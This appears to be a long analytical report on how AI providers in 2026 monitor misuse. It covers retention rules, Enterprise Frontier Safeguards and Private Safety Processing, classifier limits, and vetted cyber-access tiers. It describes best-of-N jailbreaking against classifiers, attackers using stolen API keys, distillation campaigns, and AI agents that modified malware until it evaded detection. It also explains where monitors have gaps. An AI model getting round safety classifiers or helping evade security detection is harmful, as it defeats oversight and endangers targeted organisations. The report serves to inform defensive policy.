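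How much this matters depends on how far the models speed up AI research. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and that it had seen no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. By autumn there was stronger evidence of a speed-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

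The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. It also doesn't measure how much a rival loses by getting Opus instead of Fable on some requests. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers, the same reason it gave for the limit on Fable.

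If METR's estimate is roughly right, Howard's concern about a growing advantage is plausible. The estimate also puts Anthropic in an awkward position, because the company has its own risk threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited the estimate to dispute Anthropic's judgement that its latest model had not reached that threshold. Anthropic can consistently worry about accelerations below the threshold, but it is then treating the ability as dangerous enough to keep from rivals while continuing to use it.

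Howard proposed the reverse: the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else could. He wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". This doesn't follow, because another company could use the leading model to build a stronger one. That company would then have to stop using its own model for such work, and others could overtake it. The proposal would reduce the leader's advantage, but it might speed up AI development overall, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

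### Where the restriction applies now

Anthropic told Fortune that bans on using a model to build competing systems are standard in the industry. OpenAI's terms have for years barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing ones. Such terms let a company act against customers it catches breaking them, while Anthropic's classifier intervenes in the request, whether or not the customer has broken the terms. Understanding AI judged that even after the reversal, Fable's safety filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

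In late November 2026, Anthropic's API documentation still listed "frontier_llm" as a reason for refusing a request. As with biology refusals, Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model produces no output, on the grounds that false positives are few. But few false positives doesn't mean most flags are correct. If the classifier flagged 0.03% of requests and half of those flags were wrong, false positives would make up only 0.015% of requests.

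The documentation names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with classifiers, but not Fable 5.2. Anthropic's introduction to Fable 5.2 mentions only cybersecurity and biology safeguards. That is weak evidence that the company dropped the limit, because the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also discusses only those two areas. The limit probably still applies to Fable 5.2, but the introduction doesn't confirm this or rule it out.

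## The 30-day retention rule for customers who had bought zero retention

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic began storing every prompt sent to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and every answer, for 30 days, on every platform that offered the models. Most customers saw no difference, because Anthropic already stored their data. But organisations whose contracts gave them zero data retention (ZDR) now had to let Anthropic store their data if they wanted to use its best model.

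The rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, and customers could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate technology buyers. Customers could still use older Claude models under ZDR, but they could no longer assume that the agreement would cover the next model.

Zero data retention always allowed Anthropic to keep some data. Anthropic defines it as storing no customer data after the answer is returned "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". Under earlier terms, Anthropic also kept the results of its safety classifiers, though not the text they had checked. The new rule covers all traffic, whereas a customer could reasonably have read the misuse exception as covering only particular suspicious cases.

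Anthropic had been considering a change for some time. In April 2026, it announced on its Responsible Scaling Policy page, where it tracks its commitments on severe risks, that it had completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

### Who had to change their settings

Anthropic calls the models under this rule Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six: three versions each of Fable and Mythos. The company can add any future model it considers similarly capable.

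The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR) on Anthropic's API, in Claude Code through an Enterprise plan, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for API customers without ZDR or for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored under separate consumer terms. It also didn't affect Claude's chat app for enterprises, because Anthropic already stored conversations there, even for companies that had ZDR elsewhere.

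Affected customers had to turn retention on before they could use a Covered Model. How they did so depended on where they bought access, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains:

| Platform | Where the customer turns retention on | Where the records stay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | In each workspace | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | In each workspace | With Anthropic |
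| Amazon Bedrock | In the customer's AWS settings | In AWS |
| Google Cloud | In the customer's Google Cloud settings | In Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | In each Azure subscription | Anthropic gives no location, but it is the data processor |

A workspace is a division of a customer's account with its own settings. Anthropic doesn't offer ZDR in any workspace that has access to a Covered Model, so a company that wants both has to split its work. A bank could use Fable in one workspace and keep its customer records in another that has only older models. On Foundry, it would need a second Azure subscription. The bank's privacy would then depend on its staff sending each task to the right place.

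Anthropic says the records of Bedrock customers stay in AWS, but InfoQ reported at launch that customers who used Fable 5 on Bedrock had to share their data with Anthropic. Both could be true if the records are stored on Amazon's servers and Anthropic can examine them there. That arrangement would still be a problem for customers who chose Bedrock to keep Anthropic from seeing their data.

### Misuse that a single request does not show

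Anthropic's argument for the rule starts with a limit on classifiers, which have to judge each request on its own if the provider discards requests after checking them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example of this problem that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Any security team might ask these questions, but the sequence could also be preparation for a break-in. A provider can investigate only if it still has the first conversation when the second one arrives.

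Repetition is a simpler case. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 variations and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

Anthropic could catch some of this without storing any text. It already kept classifier results for ZDR customers, so it could count how often each account was flagged. But a count can't distinguish 40 rewordings of one forbidden request from 40 different questions by a vaccine laboratory, and Anthropic's classifiers flag plenty of harmless biology. A count may also miss successful jailbreaks, the attempts that matter most, because the classifier may have failed to flag them. With the text, Anthropic can find a successful jailbreak prompt, work out why it succeeded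 and retrain the classifier. Forrester lists reducing false positives among the rule's stated purposes, which would benefit some of the customers who objected to the rule.

An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that used hundreds of fraudulent accounts and more than 3.4 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. In another campaign, by DeepSeek, Anthropic traced accounts to specific researchers through metadata, which is information about the requests rather than their content. A provider can keep metadata without keeping a customer's documents, but Anthropic had to look at the tasks themselves to learn what the accounts were trying to extract.

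Stolen credentials are the most relevant threat for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic approves these customers individually, so few are likely to be criminals. But a thief who steals an approved company's API key inherits its access. The thief may use Claude against the company that is paying for it, and each request will appear to come from a trusted customer. A change in behaviour may give the thief away, for example if someone suddenly uses an accounting firm's key to probe networks. To notice such a change, Anthropic needs some record of how the firm normally uses the model.

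### The evidence from Anthropic's two reports

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the report on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

This is the strongest evidence for the rule, but it is indirect. If Anthropic caught the attacks by comparing requests over time, it presumably held the customers' data, so most or all of those customers probably didn't have zero data retention (ZDR). The cases suggest what Anthropic might miss at a ZDR customer, but they don't show that it has missed anything, and "several" gives little idea of how common such attacks are.

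In one of several operations described in Anthropic's September report on misuse, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks. With it they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's identity platform. In another, an operator whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to register domains, send phishing emails and monitor whether security products had detected the operator's malware. When the malware was detected, AI agents modified it and tried again until it went undetected. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among this operator's targets.

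Anthropic could hardly have reconstructed these operations without records of the conversations, because many of the steps, such as configuring a server or registering a domain, are routine for any web developer. So the report supports the general claim that stored data helps investigators understand an attack.

The report gives less support to this particular rule. Almost all the misuse it describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, where ZDR customers can still have their data discarded. Someone who steals a key to a ZDR workspace can use Opus and leave no stored text behind. Anthropic would answer that the most capable models could do the most damage, and that it should not wait for an attack before monitoring them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it rests on a forecast of what Fable could do if misused.

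The cases also don't establish how long the records need to last. Thirty days would cover the whole period in which the ShinyHunters affiliates used the stolen key. But one affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. To interrupt an attack that fast, Anthropic's automated systems would have to connect the requests within minutes, which might take only a few hours of records. Keeping records for the rest of the month is mainly useful for detecting slow campaigns and investigating attacks afterwards.

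The clearest example of stored conversations proving useful did not involve customers. Anthropic's human feedback platforms lacked biology classifiers for 11 months, and Anthropic could check for misuse during that period only because it still had the transcripts. Under a 30-day retention rule, it would have had at most the last month of that traffic. This example supports keeping data for a year or more, which few zero-retention customers would accept.

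### Who can read the records, and for how long

According to Forrester, Anthropic said it would not train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything except safety. Automated systems check the stored conversations, and only a small set of approved reviewers can read them. Anthropic's systems log each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and the reviewer can't alter the log. Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and receive records of who accessed their data.

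The wording of these promises has loosened since June. Under the original version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could read a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. The current version refers to "potential harm" and gives flagging as an example of when review may happen, so other reasons may also be allowed. Under the original version, reviewers also had to use tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. The current version doesn't mention those tools, though Anthropic may still use them.

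Anthropic also widened the exceptions to deletion. It originally said it would delete everything after 30 days except in rare cases where the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Under the later wording, it can keep data once an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic's list of Covered Models still has the narrower exception.

The difference could be large, because a classifier alone can flag a conversation, whereas an investigation suggests that a person has found a reason to look further. If the classifiers that trigger fallbacks also count, a company working in virology or security research could have a good share of its conversations exempted from deletion. Anthropic calls such cases rare, which suggests a stricter test, but it doesn't say what the test is.

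Under its *Data retention policy* for the Claude app in Slack, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to two years if its classifiers flag a prompt as violating its usage policy, and it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. According to press reports in June, the same two-year limit applies to Fable 5. If so, a false positive could lead Anthropic to keep a customer's text for two years, about 24 times the advertised 30 days.

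### Customers who stayed away

The most prominent early objection came from Microsoft. The day after the launch, it was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, Reuters' Juby Babu reported, citing The Verge. The lawyers were concerned about customer data and confidential information. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Fable 5 to customers of Foundry and of its programming assistant GitHub Copilot, but left it out of the version of Copilot its own staff used, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Employees Face Limits on Claude Fable 5, Here's What's Behind It*. Staff could still use other Claude models, which had zero data retention.

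Microsoft had a particular reason to be careful because it develops its own AI models. If Anthropic's systems flagged a Microsoft employee's conversation, Anthropic's reviewers, who work for a competitor, might read it. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* also raised this risk. The accounts of the restriction are all based on The Verge's unnamed sources, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

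The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, so the public lost an independent measure of the model. The foundation keeps some of its questions private so that developers can't train on them. Testing Fable 5 would have meant letting Anthropic store those questions for 30 days. Anthropic had promised not to train on stored data, but the foundation's results are useful because nobody has to rely on such a promise.

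*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many other businesses also declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. Law firms, hospitals and banks had the most difficulty, because for them a promise not to train on data is quite different from not keeping it. A law firm has to keep its clients' information confidential, and a copy on another company's server is one more place it could leak from. American hospitals also need a contract with any supplier that handles patient records. Anthropic offers such contracts, but they allow the use of Covered Models only in certain configurations.

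A company could have its data retained even if it never bought Fable. Forrester warned that any software supplier could start using a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the risk. For example, a hospital might keep its own account on ZDR while the firm transcribing its doctors' notes turned retention on. Forrester advised buyers to require suppliers to disclose which models they used and how they handled data.

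These customers already store sensitive files with outside companies. Most law firms and banks, for example, keep email and documents with a cloud provider. The DeepLearning.AI article argues that a cloud provider can be expected to look at customers' data only when a warrant, court order or similar process requires it, whereas an AI company reviews data under its own definition of what is unsafe and can change that definition. Anthropic's edits to its help page since June give this objection some support.

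### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A recent lawsuit had shown customers that a provider can't always keep a promise to delete data. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero data retention. These customers were not part of the dispute, and most had done nothing to make their conversations relevant to it. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but it kept some of the data it had already set aside.

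OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with ZDR because it had never had their data. A contract that promises deletion after 30 days can't offer the same protection, because a court can suspend the deletion. Anthropic's rule allows for this by exempting data that the law requires it to keep. If Anthropic faced a similar order for the same length of time, it could end up holding more than five months of a customer's Fable conversations instead of 30 days' worth.

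The precedent is limited because the order required OpenAI only to preserve the logs, not to hand them over or publish them. It also left out the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT, so a court may spare business customers even when the provider holds their data. But those customers depended on the scope of the order, while much of what a ZDR customer had bought was the certainty that its protection didn't depend on how a court wrote one.

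Forrester had a different worry about outside access, noting that the 30-day window matched a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release. It concluded that safety monitoring and government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The connection is weak, since a company can let officials test a model without showing them customers' conversations. A government with a valid legal demand could still ask for stored data, as it could from any other provider.

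### The commercial risk

In the Risk Report, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also expected the 30-day rule to be "unpopular with customers" who were used to having nothing stored, and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as Axios reported.

This admission makes a purely commercial motive less likely. A company that promises not to train on the data gains little revenue from storing it, and the rule drove away some of Anthropic's highest-paying customers. Anthropic might also have hoped to protect its model from distillation, which would serve its commercial interests, but customers approved for zero data retention are unlikely to distill it.

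How much business Anthropic lost because of the rule is hard to estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the Risk Report, referred to Fable 5's "relatively low adoption rate", but the price and the broad classifiers could explain that just as well as the retention rule could. Enterprises did complain that the rule made it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

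On 19 August, five days after the Risk Report came out, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, said it expected to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. By early September, Anthropic was offering eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable while it prepared a system that could store the records in the customer's own cloud.

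## Monitoring for misuse without the provider holding the data

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Both companies wanted to detect misuse that becomes visible only across several requests, and both had customers who would not let an AI company hold their data. In both designs, the customer keeps control of the stored conversations, which the provider's software may read but its staff may not.

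Somebody still has to store the conversations. A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report on PSP. A company that bought zero data retention (ZDR) so that no copy of its prompts would exist therefore gets less than it had before. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) raised this objection in August, just after Anthropic's plan leaked. Anthropic nevertheless calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR" in its developer documentation, and the original one "Legacy ZDR".

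Many customers seem to have objected less to the stored copy of their data than to who held it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. They said that letting a new company hold their data requires them to notify their own clients and update contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and already employ people cleared to read them.

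The largest American banks helped design the system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi, spent months working on it with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Anthropic's announcement quotes only customers who liked the result, so it is better evidence of what they asked for than of how well the system works.

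### The path of a conversation

With EFS, the model answers a request as usual, and the prompt and answer then go to the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

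If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into the software it already uses for security alerts. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records to find out what happened.

PSP works in much the same way. The main difference is that OpenAI also receives a signal, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. That signal contains only the alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert.

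| | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the content | The customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Holder of the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| Software that reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or those that Amazon or Google runs on its own service |
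| Signal to the AI company | Category and severity of the alert | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement |
| Reviewer of a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Power to act | OpenAI can take enforcement action; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer investigates and responds; Anthropic's classifiers still check each request |

In August, Gogia described the two companies as disagreeing about evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. That description was out of date within two weeks, because EFS leaves investigations to the customer at least as much as PSP does.

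A customer using EFS should still check which parts are switched on. In September, Anthropic offered customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company that chose only customer-owned storage would have moved its records, but Anthropic's reviewers might still have had access to them. As Pogorelec describes it, the November version is stricter and rules out review by Anthropic's or the cloud provider's staff.

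### Software that can read what staff cannot

A classifier needs readable text, so a system has to decrypt the stored conversations before the classifier can check them. The model also needed readable text to answer the original request. Both companies promise that their employees will not see the content, but not that their systems can't read it.

OpenAI already sells a key management product that shows how a provider can separate the two. It uses what engineers call envelope encryption, which involves two kinds of key:

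1. OpenAI's systems create a data key and encrypt the content with it.
2. The customer's own key service encrypts the data key with a master key, which OpenAI never sees or stores. OpenAI keeps the data key only in this encrypted form.
3. When OpenAI's software needs the content, it asks the customer's key service to decrypt the data key, and then uses that key to decrypt the content.

Someone who stole OpenAI's disks could not read the data on them. The customer can also withdraw permission, which stops OpenAI's software from obtaining the data key. But the product works only while OpenAI can call the customer's service to encrypt and decrypt. While the customer allows this, the software, which OpenAI's engineers write, can read whatever it requests. If PSP handles keys in a similar way, encryption protects the customer against thieves and curious employees, but the customer still has to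 trust OpenAI about what the program does with the text.

Hardware can reduce the need for that trust. In confidential computing, a processor isolates a program's memory so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. With remote attestation, the processor also signs a fingerprint of the program it is running. The customer's key service can then refuse to release a key unless the fingerprint matches a version the customer has approved. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for both techniques in a conference talk (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*) and calls the field "an open area of exploration".

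Tetali also lists unsolved problems, and software updates may be the hardest of them. To keep up with attackers, a company has to change its monitoring program often, and each change alters the fingerprint. Customers can either approve every new version automatically, which means trusting the provider again, or inspect each one, which takes skills that few law firms have.

The signal that leaves the system matters as much as the keys. Suppose PSP had 20 categories and five levels of severity. An alert could then take 100 values, which is less than seven bits of information and far too little to carry even a sentence. But one bit can reveal a secret if the category is specific. An alert for "discusses a merger with company X" would reveal a great deal about a bank's business, while one for "cyberattack" would reveal little. So a customer also needs to know what the categories are and who can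 add new ones.

### Rights the sellers keep

OpenAI presented PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR. But it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from an individual customer for specific models, and its documentation describes two arrangements that can replace it. Both require advance written notice, but the documentation sets no minimum notice period.

The first, Private Retention with PSP, used to be called "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff may not review the logs unless the law requires it. OpenAI says it keeps flagged content and a sample of requests for at least one part of its API, which suggests that it does not store everything. The legal exception suggests that OpenAI could give a person access if it had to. If so, the ban on human review is partly a rule rather than a technical barrier.

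The second, Safety Retention, is more intrusive because OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation, and its staff may read that content. But OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Private Retention has no such condition, so a customer that has done nothing suspicious could still be denied ZDR on the next model.

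Either change could also affect which features a customer can use. OpenAI lists three parts of its API as eligible for both arrangements, including the ones developers use for ordinary text requests. Full ZDR also covers image generation, live audio and transcription. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can keep processing patient records under either arrangement, but only through the parts of the API that the agreement covers.

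Anthropic's rights mainly concern the temporary ZDR it has offered since September. Eligible customers can use it with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal applications, but companies that build products on Claude need separate terms to extend it to their clients. Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse", so it doesn't need to find misuse first.

On Amazon Bedrock, customers eligible for EFS have ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 only through 31 December 2026, according to AWS's documentation for its European cloud. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS says EFS should eventually let customers supply their own storage and keys.

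### What control over the data costs

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and leaves its API prices and rate limits unchanged. Customers who store the records themselves pay their cloud provider for storage, reading and writing the data, and moving it out of the cloud.

For text, the cloud bill should be small. Suppose a company sends Fable 5.2 100,000 requests a day, each with 10,000 input tokens and an answer of 1,000. Over 30 days, that makes 30 billion input tokens and 3 billion output tokens, which cost $360,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. At about four bytes per token, the records take up 132 gigabytes. Assume that the cloud provider charges 2.5 cents per gigabyte for a month's storage, $5 per million writes, and 10 cents per gigabyte for moving data out:

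- Storage costs $3.30.
- Writing 3 million records costs $15.
- Moving all the data out once, so that the monitoring software can read it, costs $13.20.

The total is $31.50, excluding the small charge for each read. If the software had to fetch every record 30 times to compare it with later traffic, the total would rise to about $414, which is about 0.1% of what the company pays for the model. Images and long files would cost more.

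Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. If the monitoring flagged one request in every 10,000, the company would have 300 flags a month to review. Reviewing each for half an hour at $100 an hour would cost $15,000 a month. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers would have done part of this work. Gogia similarly said of PSP that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

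OpenAI's published charge is for control over where content is stored, which does not determine who can read it. OpenAI adds 10% to the price of models released since 5 March 2026 when a customer uses its regional endpoints, which keep stored content in a chosen country or region. If the company in the example used GPT-6 Astra instead, its bill would be $450,000, and regional storage would add $45,000, far more than the cloud bill for EFS.

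The extra charge also buys less in some places than in others. OpenAI stores and processes data regionally in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In Japan, Canada and five other countries, it offers only regional storage and may process the content elsewhere. Account data and usage statistics may leave any region. Customers outside the United States also need approval for ZDR or another of OpenAI's retention controls before they can use the service.

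### What customers could use by December 2026

OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP and publish a technical white paper in September. Its documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option and refers customers to a guide and the white paper. To use it, customers have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP doesn't extend to ChatGPT's consumer plans, which never had ZDR.

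Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS reached public beta in late November. It worked on Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come, so customers there had to choose between the temporary ZDR and the ordinary 30-day rule. On Bedrock and Google's own version of the Claude service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its environment. That should satisfy customers who chose Bedrock to keep their data away from Anthropic.

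The beta is public, but applying does not guarantee access, according to Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Bedrock customers also had little time, because the beta opened about five weeks before their temporary ZDR was due to end. A large bank may need longer than that to approve a new storage system.

### When the customer investigates itself

Leaving investigations to the customer works best when the customer's credentials have been stolen. The customer is then a victim, or at least pays for the thief's usage, so it has a strong reason to act on an alert. It also knows things the provider doesn't, such as whether its own security team had scheduled a test attack.

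The incentives are worse when the customer or one of its employees is responsible for the misuse. A company that finds an employee using Claude to break into a competitor's network might prefer to handle it privately. A front company set up to misuse the model would learn from each alert which of its activities looked suspicious. The provider vets customers before giving them these terms, which makes a front company less likely but does little about a rogue employee.

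PSP has an advantage here, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can restrict the account even if the customer does nothing. But OpenAI may also act on a false alarm, because it can't read the conversations to see that they are harmless. Suppose a law firm is defending a client accused of hacking, and its conversations trigger a severe cyberattack alert. The firm can appeal and may choose to share content in support, but that content is probably privileged. A customer with very sensitive data may therefore have the most trouble showing that an alert was false.

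Both companies also give up one way to improve their safeguards, because their staff can't study the text of successful jailbreaks. Under EFS, Anthropic does not use the stored conversations to train classifiers, and its staff don't learn which flags were wrong unless a customer tells them. Anthropic says human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. If customers don't report the false positives they find, these errors may continue for longer.

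Attacks that involve several customers are even harder to detect. One operation in Anthropic's September report on misuse targeted about 50 organisations, using an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If an attacker ran something similar through keys stolen from ten companies, each company's storage would hold about a tenth of the evidence. Anthropic says effective detection has to connect activity across accounts, and OpenAI also mentions attackers who coordinate across them. In their announcements, neither company explains how the software would compare conversations held by different customers under different keys. The comparison would presumably be harder on Bedrock and Google Cloud, where separate companies run the monitoring.

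### Courts and independent checks

With customer-held storage, OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve in a case like the ChatGPT preservation order of 2025. But the customer would still have the records, and a court can order it to produce them. A bank that used ZDR had no log of its employees' prompts on the provider's side, but with PSP or EFS the bank itself holds one, which a regulator or an opponent in a lawsuit may ask for. Most banks already keep email and documents for such purposes, so they may not mind much, but a law firm that wanted to leave no record has more reason to object.

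If OpenAI stores the content and the customer holds the keys, OpenAI could give a court the encrypted data, but the court couldn't read it without the customer's cooperation. Private Retention offers weaker protection because OpenAI manages the storage and allows human review when the law requires it.

Customers also need a way to check that the systems do what the companies promise. Gogia thought PSP's design was entirely feasible and that the difficulty was verification. A customer can inspect its own storage and its key service's log, which shows when the provider's software requested a key. These records don't show what the software then did with the text. Neither company's announcement mentions an independent audit of its system.

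In November, OpenAI started a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Assessors with that kind of access could check whether PSP's signal contains only a category and a severity, and whether any employee can see the text. A bank's examiners would probably trust such a finding more than the same statement from OpenAI.

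## Selling less restricted models to vetted customers

Security teams often need the same help that attackers want. A team may have to write an exploit for a flaw to find out how serious it is. A classifier that has only the request can't determine whether the person asking owns the system. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer less restricted models to vetted customers. These customers give up some privacy and accept limits on how they use the model, but only some pay a higher price.

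### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first chose the customers itself. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

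On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

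Security professionals outside these organisations could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had opened in April. Joining was free, but the programme covered only Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos, divided the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members to the highest one.

Defense Access, the lowest tier, accepts individuals as well as organisations. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, handles Anthropic's identity checks, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they have certain security controls.

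Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission, and it requires proof of competence. A testing firm can qualify by showing a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm without that kind of proof needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.

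Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It released the program alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Botcrawl reported that by April individuals could verify their identity on a public web page, while companies applied through their OpenAI representative.

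This programme probably reached far more people than Glasswing. AlgeriaTech put the number of verified defenders in the thousands in May, when Glasswing had about 50 members. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one Glasswing member could be a company with thousands of engineers.

In August, OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work and accepts individuals. Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

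OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. If they stop meeting the security requirements, they can lose access and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI asks organisations about their security work and the tasks they want to do. It says it also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so a trustworthy applicant could still lose out to one who would strengthen it more.

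By late November 2026, the two companies' tiers looked like this:

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Most capable models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, exploit development | Mythos 5.2 |
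| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attacks on critical infrastructure with the owner's permission | Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | GPT-6 Sol |
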